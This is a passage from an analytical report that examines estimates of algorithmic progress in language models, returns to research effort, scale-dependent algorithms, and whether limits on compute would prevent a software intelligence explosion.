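In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analyzed more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by how well each model predicted the text in two standard collections. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months.

Software improvements made training about 22,000 times as efficient over the whole period, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). Training compute grew about ten-million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, software contributed about 38% of the combined gain, which is within the range Grace found for older fields.

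The figure of 22,000 is much less precise than it looks, because the 90% interval for the halving time runs from about 2 to 22 months. Over ten years, software would become 44 times as efficient at the slow end of that interval and 10^18 times as efficient at the fast end. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a summary of the same research, gives a narrower range of 5 to 14 months, which still implies a ten-year gain of anywhere from 380-fold to 17-million-fold.

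Another problem is that the equation Ho and colleagues fitted assumes that software improves steadily over time, so it treats all models from the same year as having equally good software. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that some developers have better methods than others, and that they choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. A company with excellent methods might need only a modest amount of data, while a weaker company uses far more to keep up. Their models would perform about equally well, so data would seem to make little difference. The equation would then attribute gains from using more data to the passage of time.

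A simplified version of the equation shows how much this could matter. If L is a model's prediction error, D is the amount of training data and t is the year, then

ln L = constant − b·ln D − g·t

Here b measures how much extra data helps, and g measures how much the error falls each year with the same amount of data. To match last year's error, a developer can reduce ln D by g/b, so g/b is the yearly rate of software progress. Underestimating b therefore overstates that rate. In experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, b is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' data gave about 0.04. Whitfill's "first-pass" conclusion is that Ho and colleagues overstated the rate about ninefold.

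Whitfill's factor of nine applies to the yearly growth rate. Because growth compounds, dividing that rate by nine reduces the total gain over the whole period from 22,000-fold to about threefold. Gundlach and colleagues describe the correction as reducing estimated progress by about an order of magnitude, which could be misread as meaning that the total gain was about 2,000-fold.

Whitfill's corrected rate of about 12% a year amounts to a threefold gain in a decade, which is hard to believe. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, released in 2020, and does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates that this comparison implies a twofold to fivefold efficiency gain each year.

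Whitfill treats the factor of nine as uncertain, since the two values of b could differ for many reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the models in their data. The bias could also go the other way, if the developers with the best methods also have the most data. Whitfill simulated records in which software really improved by 45% a year. The standard approach gave 93% a year when better methods tended to go with less data, and 16.5% when they tended to go with more. These numbers depend on how much developers differ, which nobody knows.

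### More recent estimates

Most AI tests become too easy within a few years, so a single test can't track progress for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and four colleagues, therefore puts the results of many tests on one scale. Chan and colleagues took their 4.5-month doubling time for training efficiency from that paper. This is a gain of 6.3 times a year, about twice the rate from the older language-model data.

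According to Epoch AI, the method behind this figure gives efficiency gains of anywhere from 2 to 50 times a year, depending on the family of models, and two other methods in the same paper give about 10 and 20 times. Efficiency doubles every 12 months at the slow end of the first range and about every two months at the fast end. Every date in Chan and colleagues' example changes in proportion to the doubling time, so their tenfold speed-up would take nearly four years at the slow end and about eight months at the fast end, instead of 17 months.

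All these figures are for training. The number of AI researchers that a company's chips can run depends more directly on how much compute a finished model uses. *The price of progress* (2025), by Gundlach and three colleagues, estimates this from the prices that companies charge to run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Tadepalli reports its result for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The compute needed to reach a fixed score fell 3.2-fold a year, after removing about 1.3-fold a year for better hardware. Software therefore accounts for about four fifths of the two gains combined.

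| What software made cheaper | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Training an image classifier | 2.5 times | 1.4 to 8 times |
| Training a language model, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 times |
| Training a model to a given level on the combined scale | 6 times | 2 to 50 times |
| Running a model at a fixed GPQA Diamond score | 3.2 times | 1.5 to 6.8 times |

The image-classifier figures come from older research that Tadepalli cites. The estimate for running costs has the narrowest range, but it is based on a few models over about a year and a half, and it changes a lot depending on the score chosen.

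Some of the software progress in these records may be due to hardware. Developers can make a model about ten times cheaper to run by using 10 to 100 times as much compute to train it. They can also use distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took only 3% as much compute to train. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, even though DistilBERT's training depended on that model's output.

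Ho's best guess is that software now makes training about ten times as efficient each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This is higher than most estimates in the table, partly because it includes the later stages of training, for which there is little public data. He admits that his guess might change from day to day. He also notes that, at ten times a year, DeepSeek-V3's software should be about a million times as efficient as that of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are not very different. He suspects that much of the gain came from better training data. If so, counting only new algorithms would miss a large part of software progress.

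Software and hardware still seem to contribute about equally to AI progress. On the Rosetta Stone paper's combined scale, software has recently added 0.30 units of capability a year and compute 0.27, so software accounts for 52% of the gain.

### From rates of progress to returns on effort

Researchers estimate r by comparing these rates with the growth of research effort. Fully automated research can accelerate only if r is above 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) measured effort by the number of papers published in each field, using a public database of research. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated r for computer chess in *Estimating idea production*, a 2024 survey of methods.

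| Field | Central estimate of r | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 (95%) |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 (90%) |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 (90%) |

Tadepalli calculated the interval for chess from the standard error in the survey. Ho and Whitfill also studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The 90% interval for reinforcement learning is 0.38 to 2.71.

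Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1, and it depends on an assumed rate of software progress. Ho and Whitfill used the older figure of about three times a year. r would be about 4 if software had improved tenfold a year while the number of papers grew as it did, and about 0.2 if Whitfill's factor of nine were right. Uncertainty about the rate of progress alone could therefore change the result from a strong acceleration to a rapid slowdown.

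### Why head counts are a poor measure of effort

Counting a field's papers or authors leaves out much of the work behind its progress. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses residual connections, an idea that owes a lot to computer vision. A count of language researchers would miss the vision researchers who helped develop that idea, but adding every vision researcher would include many whose work never helped language models. Counts based on publications also miss the many people who train models at AI companies and publish nothing.

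Grace had the same trouble with chess. Houdini, the top-rated program when she wrote, had one author, Robert Houdart. But Houdart said it would not have been nearly as strong without ideas from two open-source programs, and volunteers sent him positions it played badly. Counting only him would greatly understate the effort behind the program. For this reason, most of Grace's data cover results rather than the effort that produced them.

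Because r depends only on growth, leaving people out of a count would not matter if their numbers grew at the same rate as everyone else's. But different groups have grown at very different rates. OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022, while Tadepalli reports growth of only about 23% a year for research and engineering staff across the sector. If software efficiency triples each year, OpenAI's figure gives an r of 1.3 and the sector's gives 5.3.

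Neither count is clearly right. OpenAI's researchers build on work published outside the company, so the company's own growth probably overstates how fast the total effort has grown, which would make r too low. But outside ideas may be less useful to a company that trains very large models, because nobody has tested them at that scale. A company's staff also includes people who do no research, and a new employee may contribute much less than an experienced one.

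### Compute and effort rose together

Even a perfect count of researchers would leave a more basic problem, because the same companies were buying far more compute at the same time. Ho and Whitfill give yearly growth rates for OpenAI since late 2022, as natural logarithms. Staff grew at 0.85 and spending on compute at 1.3, and they put the growth in software efficiency at 1.1. Suppose that each input contributes in proportion to its own growth:

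1.1 = a × 0.85 + c × 1.3

Here a is the number of times efficiency doubles when staff doubles and compute stays fixed, and c is the number of times it doubles when compute doubles and staff stays fixed. One equation can't determine two unknowns, so very different explanations fit the record exactly.

| Explanation | a (staff) | c (compute) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff produced all the progress | 1.29 | 0 |
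| Each produced half | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| Compute produced all the progress | 0 | 0.85 |

These explanations imply opposite outcomes if AI took over the research and the supply of chips stopped growing. In the top row, a is above 1 and progress would accelerate. In the bottom row, even an enormous artificial workforce would achieve nothing without more chips. More years of data would not help to decide between the explanations if staff and compute kept growing at these same steady rates.

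Ho and Whitfill need an outside assumption to choose between them. They assume that each input's importance matches its share of research spending, and put compute's share at about two thirds. r is then about 0.96 for the two inputs together, and about a third of that if only the workforce can grow. The same adjustment also brings all their estimates from paper counts below 1. The result depends on the spending assumption, which holds only if markets are competitive and researchers can partly make up for missing compute.

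Growth in compute can also be counted as software progress. Chan and colleagues note that some methods, including the Transformer, bring much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. If a company adopts such a method and then trains larger models every year, measured efficiency keeps rising even without new ideas. This would make r look higher than it would be on fixed hardware. But most estimates leave out progress in the later stages of training and in the tools that models use, which would make estimates of r too low.

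The steady split between hardware and software gains in these records is therefore hard to interpret. Hardware may have limited software progress, with new methods appearing as soon as there was enough compute to test and benefit from them. Or research and hardware may have advanced separately because both attracted more money. The records fit both explanations, which is partly why Sandberg and Moravec could interpret them so differently.

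Periods when only one input grew would be more informative. By Moravec's account, 1960 to 1990 was one such period, and the poor progress he saw suggests that more researchers achieved little without more compute for each program. But there is no measure of software efficiency for those years to check this against, and the field was also short of money.

Ho, however, wrote in early 2026 that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thought better data was the most likely reason. This suggests that software can advance for a while without ever-larger training runs, but not necessarily without more chips. OpenAI more than doubled its total compute in about the same period, and its researchers could have used the extra chips for experiments.

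## Controlled tests of whether software gains depend on hardware

Published records can't separate the effects of software and hardware, because developers improved their methods and bought more compute at the same time. In an experiment, researchers can change the algorithm and keep the compute fixed. They can also train an old design and a new one with increasing amounts of compute and see whether the gap between them grows.

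A scale-dependent improvement is a software advance that helps more as developers use more compute. If the biggest past advances were of this kind, much of their value came from hardware, and software would have improved more slowly on a fixed supply of chips.

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether software gains in language models depend on hardware. They wanted to find out which changes produced the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

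### Removing one improvement at a time

The researchers began with a small transformer of 3.6 million parameters, swapped individual components for older or alternative versions, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error. The largest effect came from normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers inside a network in a manageable range. Moving it to its modern position made training 1.87 times as efficient. A modern optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, improved efficiency by a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of encoding word order improved it by a factor of 1.44. Other changes made less difference.

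When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four changes that developers have made to the transformer since 2017, they found that together the changes had made it 1.33 times as efficient. Multiplying the gains from each change separately gives 3.55 times. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T because nothing around it fits. Reversing one change at a time can therefore make each change look more important than it was.

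Moving all the way from the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design for language before the transformer, to a modern transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain. Adding published estimates for three changes that were hard to test at this size, including better training data, raises the total to about 76-fold. Ho and colleagues had estimated a gain 290 times larger than that.

### Old and new designs with more compute

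The networks in these tests were tiny compared with the models in the historical records, so Gundlach and colleagues next trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. Let C be the number of operations used in training, and E the prediction error above the lowest level that any model could reach. The curves that fit the results are

transformer: E = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: E = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

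The transformer's error falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage depends on how low an error the developer wants.

| Target for E | Transformer needs | LSTM needs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | about 1.3 × 10^15 operations | about 10^16 | 7.9 |
| 2.5 | about 3.4 × 10^16 operations | about 10^18 | 29 |

On these curves, the transformer's advantage roughly doubles each time the LSTM's budget grows tenfold. The four later changes to the transformer would help by a similar factor at any size, since reversing all of them only changed the exponent from 0.093 to 0.089.

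The ratio of 29 is less certain than the ratio of 7.9 because it relies on extrapolation. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and probably took around 10^17 operations to train, so estimating the compute an LSTM would need to reach the harder target means extending the LSTM curve to about ten times that amount.

Chess programs allow a similar test without any training, because a tester can run a program on a slower computer or give it less time per move. In the hypothetical match described earlier, the gain was a hundredfold on the old computer and 10,000-fold on the new one, so on a logarithmic scale the old computer would have allowed only half the gain seen on the new one. Running a modern engine on an old computer therefore better shows what programmers could have achieved without faster machines.

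### How much of the past each change explains

To compare their results with the historical estimate, Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for the compute behind a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between network size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
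| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All changes | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The second row is about whether developers use a training budget to train a large network on little text or a smaller one on more text. Kaplan scaling, an influential rule from 2020, favoured large networks. The Chinchilla rule of 2022 increases network size and data equally, and its advantage over Kaplan scaling grows with the budget once models are large. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that developers followed Kaplan scaling first and the Chinchilla rule later, though for many models nobody outside the company knows which rule was used.

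Two scale-dependent improvements therefore account for 88% of the gain. But the estimate relies heavily on extrapolation. Ho, writing for Epoch AI about an earlier version of the paper, objected that the paper extrapolated its results by five orders of magnitude and that scale dependence might itself change with scale. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, with the curves fixed at 10^16 operations, moves the total gain from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and 35,860. The two scale-dependent improvements account for most of the gain throughout that range.

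The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers spent years learning how to train large transformers well and few have made the same effort for LSTMs. Better training settings for LSTMs could narrow the gap or change its slope.

However, the table may understate scale dependence. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites later research that found a sevenfold gain at 10^22 operations, and other research that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20. These estimates differ in size, but in both the gain grows with compute.

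### Progress without a new idea

Scale dependence also makes the measured rate of software progress depend on which older algorithm is used for comparison. Suppose a developer adopts a mixture-of-experts transformer that is twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer at every scale, then keeps the same design for several years while training larger models each year. Its advantage over the ordinary transformer stays twofold, so measured progress is zero. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as the models grow.

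The developer has invented nothing in that time, so the 63% is an example of compute growth that can be mistaken for software progress and inflate estimates of r.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that software gains from 2012 to 2023 totaled perhaps 20-fold with training compute fixed at 10^16 operations. That is a doubling about every two and a half years, compared with about every 11 months when compute rises as it did in practice. Moore's law alone would give a 32-fold gain over ten years.

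An AI company that stopped getting new chips would keep the advantages its existing chips had made possible, so it wouldn't fall back to the slow progress of tiny models. But those advantages would stop growing, and further progress would have to come from new ideas that work at the scale the company had already reached.

Nobody knows how many such ideas there are. Progress at small scale suggests a slow pace, but Forethought points out that the evidence also supports the view that a company with far more compute than anyone has today might find many of them. If each level of compute makes a different set of ideas worthwhile, the number that researchers found at one level is a poor guide to how many are available at the next.

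### Late ideas have larger effects

Scale dependence strengthens Sandberg's argument that change will be abrupt if the software arrives late. He argues that the longer the wait, the more copies people can run. If the missing idea is also scale-dependent, a longer wait makes it a larger improvement over the method it replaces. On the figures above, if researchers had discovered the transformer when they were training LSTMs with 10^16 operations, they would have gained a factor of about eight. If they had discovered it only when training compute reached its 2023 level, they would have gained a factor of about 350 all at once.

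But a larger effect is also easier to notice. Forethought argues that by 2026 even a badly built transformer would have beaten an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly have missed it. If so, growing compute would lead researchers to discover such an idea sooner, as well as making its effect larger. This argument applies to ideas that somebody is likely to try at large scale in some crude form. It is less reassuring about a method like the one Byrnes expects, which might need several ideas to work at all.

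### Two sizes of network

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divided algorithms into those that depend on large amounts of compute and those that don't, then tested some of each on networks of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. The table gives the training efficiency with each algorithm relative to an unmodified network of the same size, so a figure below 1 means the algorithm made training less efficient.

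| Change | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary encoding of word order | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Both, with a faster method of computing attention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Attention is the step in which a transformer relates each token to the others, and the last two changes reduce the computation in that step. Sanderson and colleagues had classified both as compute-dependent. Both did harm in the smaller network and almost none in the larger one, which is the direction they expected. They conclude that restricting hardware would slow progress but not stop it, because the changes in the first three rows help even small models.

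The results support the distinction only weakly. Neither compute-dependent method did better than the unmodified network at either size, so their benefit at large scale remains a prediction. The supposedly compute-independent gains also shrank, with the combined gain falling from 3.5 times to 1.8 times when the network roughly doubled in size. Sanderson and colleagues stopped every run after 50,000 steps, while full training takes about 600,000.

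Tests of training also don't measure gains in how efficiently models run, which matter for an intelligence explosion. Multi-query attention does little for training, but in its inventor's own test it made a model produce text about 12 times as fast. A company with a fixed number of chips could use a gain like that to run more artificial researchers.

### A contest on fixed hardware

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set prediction error as quickly as possible. Entrants use eight H100 processors, and the model is about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Because the processors and the data stay the same, any improvement has to come from software.

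Training took 45 minutes at the start, in May 2024. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes (METR, 2026). An automated research system from the company Recursive later cut it to 77.5 seconds (BestHub, *Recursive AI's First Results*), about 35 times as fast as at the start.

At least one idea from the contest has worked at much larger scale. Muon, the optimiser behind the third record, was later used to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Its inventors had worked out many of its details in an even smaller contest, for image classifiers.

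The contest is an imperfect test of whether research can progress without growing hardware, though. METR estimates that ideas imported from papers and software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas by a further factor of 3, and ideas invented in the contest by a further factor of 1.6. On a logarithmic scale, the imported ideas account for more than half of the speed-up. Some of these ideas came from developers with far more compute, such as Google, whose Gemma 2 model inspired several changes. But later contestants relied less on outside work. A third of the records since January 2025 used new ideas, compared with one of the first 20.

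Gains from the contest mostly carry over to a moderately larger network. In October 2024, when contestants had made the small network about 3.5 times as fast to train, the organisers applied the resulting recipe to a network with 1.5 billion parameters. According to a copy of the contest's page on Ecosyste.ms, the larger network matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense for $233, while the standard recipe costs 2.5 times as much. The organisers concede that some of their tricks probably won't work at larger scales.

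Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, used the contest to estimate how fast software improves when model size stays fixed. From 2019 to 2026, the operations needed for a GPT-2-sized model fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year. The estimate of r for language models, 1.89, assumed a factor of about three a year. With a factor of 1.6 and the same growth in research effort, r would be about 0.8, and fully automated research would slow down instead of accelerating.

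That estimate leaves out better data, which seems to matter a great deal at this scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with every combination of seven public recipes and seven public data sets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, switching from the oldest data to the newest made training 12 times as efficient, while switching from the oldest recipe to the newest made it 3.7 times as efficient. Changing both made it about 15 times as efficient, or 1.57 times a year, compared with 1.24 times a year for the recipes alone. Better data therefore accounted for more than half of the gain from these public methods. Even with data included, the public methods improved no faster than the 1.6 times a year that Gundlach found without it.

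Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of data matters less for large networks, which have room to learn from almost everything. They also report Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could easily do the work of testing data sets. Progress from better data might therefore speed up a lot once research is automated, even on fixed hardware.

The cost of matching GPT-2 has fallen faster than either estimate suggests. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who spent about $73 in January 2026 on a result that cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. Karpathy took many of the improvements from the speedrun. Gundlach estimates that hardware became about ten times cheaper for the same computing power between 2019 and 2024. That leaves a factor of about 60 for software, data and better use of the chips, or a factor of about 1.8 per year.

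### Predicting large runs from small ones

Gundlach and colleagues argue that scarce compute could keep researchers from discovering scale-dependent ideas, as well as from benefiting from them, because such ideas may look unimpressive in a small test. But their own experiment revealed the transformer's steeper curve with little compute. The final runs took three days on eight processors of an already old type and used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute behind a notable model in 2023. Testing an idea at several small sizes can sometimes show that its advantage is growing, even if it is still modest at the largest size tested.

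Kaplan scaling shows the risk of relying on this method. It also came from fitting curves to fairly small runs, and later researchers traced its errors partly to the size of those runs and to details of parameter counting and training setup. The errors did little harm in small models but more in large ones.

Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other ideas help only larger models. Training a model to reason at length probably wouldn't have been worthwhile with GPT-2, but it became very valuable with larger models, and no test on a GPT-2-sized network would have shown this.

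Small experiments are therefore useful for screening ideas, but developers still need some large ones. A speedrun entry takes less than two minutes to run, though contestants repeat it many times to rule out luck. METR (2026) notes that a developer may have to spend millions of dollars on compute before it knows whether some changes to the training of the largest models work. Changes to the later stages of training, or to how finished models are run, are often cheaper to test.

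### Giving researchers less compute

These experiments vary the compute used to train a model, so they don't show how much compute researchers need to find an improvement. Ho and Whitfill propose measuring that directly, through trials in which researchers work with restricted compute. In early 2026, Ho still listed the question as one that people should investigate.

Suppose two equally skilled teams spend three months on the same problem, one with 80 processors and the other with eight. If they make about the same progress, ideas are the main limit, and a large AI workforce could make a lot of progress with existing chips. If the second team makes only a tenth as much progress, experiments are the limit, and extra researchers would mostly wait for processors.

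METR's speedrun tests are close to such a trial, but use AI agents instead of people. METR gave several models the March 2026 record as a starting point and let them experiment continuously on four machines like the one used in the contest. The best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, found real improvements and were more cost-effective than human contestants up to a budget of at most about $3,000. Newer models may do better. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, but METR thinks some of this spending was wasted because the agents had no reason to economise. Repeating the test with one machine, or a quarter of one, would show how much of the compute the agents needed.

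A trial on a small problem would still miss ideas that help only at large scale, since both teams would reject them. It would also test only a narrow range of compute per researcher. If 20 million artificial researchers replaced 5,000 people on the same chips, each would have 1/4,000 of the compute that a person has now, a far larger cut than a tenfold one.

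## What company data say about trading researchers for computing power

The compute-bottleneck objection to a software intelligence explosion is that if millions of AIs took over a company's research but had to share its existing chips, most of them might spend their time waiting for experiments. Researchers usually can't tell whether an idea works until they train a model with it. AIs could choose experiments more carefully and stop failing ones early, but once experiments were as efficient as possible, the supply of chips would limit how fast research could go. And because ideas get harder to find, each advance would need more experiments than the last, so progress on fixed hardware would slow down.

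The objection depends on how far extra thought can make up for missing experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution (σ), which they can sometimes estimate from company spending.

### A measure of how easily one input replaces another

Suppose the price of compute halves relative to researchers' pay. If σ is 1, a company doubles the compute it uses per researcher, and the split of its research budget stays the same. If σ is 2, it uses four times as much, so compute takes a larger share of the budget. If σ is 0.5, it uses about 1.4 times as much and compute's share falls, because extra compute is of little use without more researchers.

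The same number determines what happens when a company adds researchers but no chips. The usual formula for research effort is

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is experiment compute, L is research labour and γ is the weight of compute. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). The table gives the increase in research effort when compute stays fixed, the two inputs have equal weight, and they start out in balance.

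| σ | Twice the researchers | 4,000 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 1.38 times | 5 times | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 1.40 times | 13 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 63 times | no limit |
| 2 | 1.46 times | about 1,000 times | no limit |

When σ is below 1, adding researchers cannot raise effort above a ceiling. But the first column hardly changes from top to bottom, so a company that has only ever doubled its staff would find it very hard to estimate its own σ.

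### When progress can keep accelerating

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) put this formula into the growth equation for software, assuming that AIs do the research and hardware is fixed. They ask under what conditions the growth rate would rise without limit.

| σ | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ)λ > β |
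| Below 1 | β < 0 |

When σ is above 1, labour can eventually substitute for compute, and the condition is the familiar one that returns to research effort (r) exceed 1. When σ is exactly 1, the fixed supply of compute reduces the gain from each extra researcher, so r has to be higher. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives compute a weight of about two thirds, which would require r to exceed 3.

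When σ is below 1, effort cannot rise above its ceiling while ideas keep getting harder to find, so growth slows. The only exception is if β is negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, because human researchers alone would then be enough to cause an explosion.

Progress can still be abrupt when σ is below 1. At 0.83, a company that automated its research could speed it up as much as 32-fold before reaching the ceiling. Even a few months at half that speed would produce several years' worth of ordinary software progress.

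### Estimating σ from prices

Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of σ for AI research. They used 27 company-years of data between 2014 and 2024 from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. If a company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute for a given amount of research, the formula implies

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

where w is researchers' pay and p is the price of compute. Chips have become much cheaper relative to staff, so w/p has risen. σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when w/p rises by 1%. Each company has its own constant, so the estimate comes from changes within companies over time and ignores fixed differences between, say, DeepMind and DeepSeek.

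With raw compute as the input, the estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.66 after allowing for guesswork in the data. The 95% interval is roughly 1.3 to 3.9. This result suggests that researchers' thinking can easily replace experiments.

Their second model assumes that useful experiments must be nearly as large as the models a company is about to build. The input is then the number of near-frontier experiments, which is research compute divided by training compute. The estimate of σ becomes −0.10, with an interval of roughly −0.9 to 0.7. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

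The two intervals lie on opposite sides of 1, so random error is unlikely to explain the gap. The models disagree because they make opposite assumptions about what happened to prices. For example, if the price of a unit of compute falls to a tenth of what it was, pay stays the same, and new models need 1,000 times as much compute, then an experiment at 1% of the size of a new model costs 100 times as much as before. Over the period, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If compute was getting cheaper, they were replacing people with it. If experiments were getting more expensive, companies kept paying for them because people could not replace them.

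Whitfill and Wu see advantages in both models. The data for the raw-compute model are somewhat better. But if that model were right, the estimate should not have changed when they took the size of training runs into account, and it changed completely.

### Weak data

The biggest problem is that companies rarely disclose their research compute. According to press reports, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu therefore set research compute at a third of training compute for every company in every year.

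This weakens the second model most. The number of near-frontier experiments is research compute divided by training compute, and that ratio is assumed to be constant, although the model is supposed to measure how companies adjust it. The model accounts for 98% of the variation in the data, but some of that fit is automatic because training compute appears on both sides of the regression.

The ratio may be far off. Epoch AI points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates research from training. An error that stayed the same every year wouldn't matter, because the constant in the equation would absorb it, but the ratio seems to change. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and expected to spend $9 billion the year after, while the final training run for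 its main new model got smaller.

The other figures are also rough. Headcounts include staff who do no research, some of the pay data come from job postings and salary websites, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each company used in each year. The raw-compute estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently, and to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1 in their theory, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out 1. The second model's estimates are more consistent, ranging from −0.77 to 0.13 across the checks, but every check assumes a fixed ratio.

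*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls their earlier findings inconclusive. It suggests that AI companies could give teams random amounts of staff and compute, or run the same experiment with AI agents, which would cost less. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But doubling only one of these might yield 33% more progress if σ = 0.5 and 46% more if σ = 2, and few managers could tell the two apart. Because the difference is so small, an experiment would have to vary the ratio of staff to compute by much more than a factor of two.

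### Reasons to doubt a hard limit

Before Whitfill and Wu's estimate, the debate relied on figures from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI cited an estimate of σ of about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calculates that this value would limit AI research to about six times its present speed, no matter how many AIs did the work or how clever they were. The economic estimates he had heard of range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the limit between about 2 and 100 times the present speed. He gives several reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research.

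One good reason to distrust the manufacturing figure is that economists usually measure σ over short periods, in which the ratio of labour to capital changes by a factor of about two. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because businesses invent new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. That can take people decades, but Davidson thinks fast AIs might reorganise their research in days or weeks. This is a weaker reason to expect a high σ, because nobody knows whether any way of doing AI research can make good use of thousands of times more thought per chip.

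Davidson's strongest reply is that better software also makes experiments cheaper. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs then grow with software quality A. Doubling both doubles research effort whatever σ is, so effort rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of software is proportional to

A^(λ−β)

On this assumption σ drops out and progress accelerates whenever r is above 1.

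Those who believe in the bottleneck can argue that only near-frontier experiments matter. If a company uses its efficiency gains to build more capable models, its largest training runs use as much compute as before, so it can't run any more experiments at 1% of that size. Davidson replies that researchers may learn to extrapolate from smaller and smaller experiments. He adds that near-frontier experiments have become scarcer over the past ten years, because training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, yet software progress has not slowed.

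That would be strong evidence if it held for individual companies, but it may not. A company that increases its whole compute budget as fast as its largest run can do as many near-frontier experiments as ever, even if the world as a whole can do fewer. Research staff also grew quickly over the decade, which might have compensated for fewer experiments. Such compensation would count against a σ near zero but would be compatible with many higher values.

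Davidson also argues that the ceilings are implausibly low. AIs could improve every part of the process, think of better ideas, design better experiments and run them at smaller scale. After talking with AI researchers, he considers a limit below ten times today's speed implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, which puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. This is a judgement about work that nobody has seen, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

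Davidson also argues that AI can improve by many routes, such as better training data or better tools for finished models, and that it is enough for one of them to need little compute. But the gains from such a route may be limited. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that runs at half the speed a chip allows. AIs might improve the code quickly and with little compute, but they can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such cases to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls on the parts of the problem where AI helps less.

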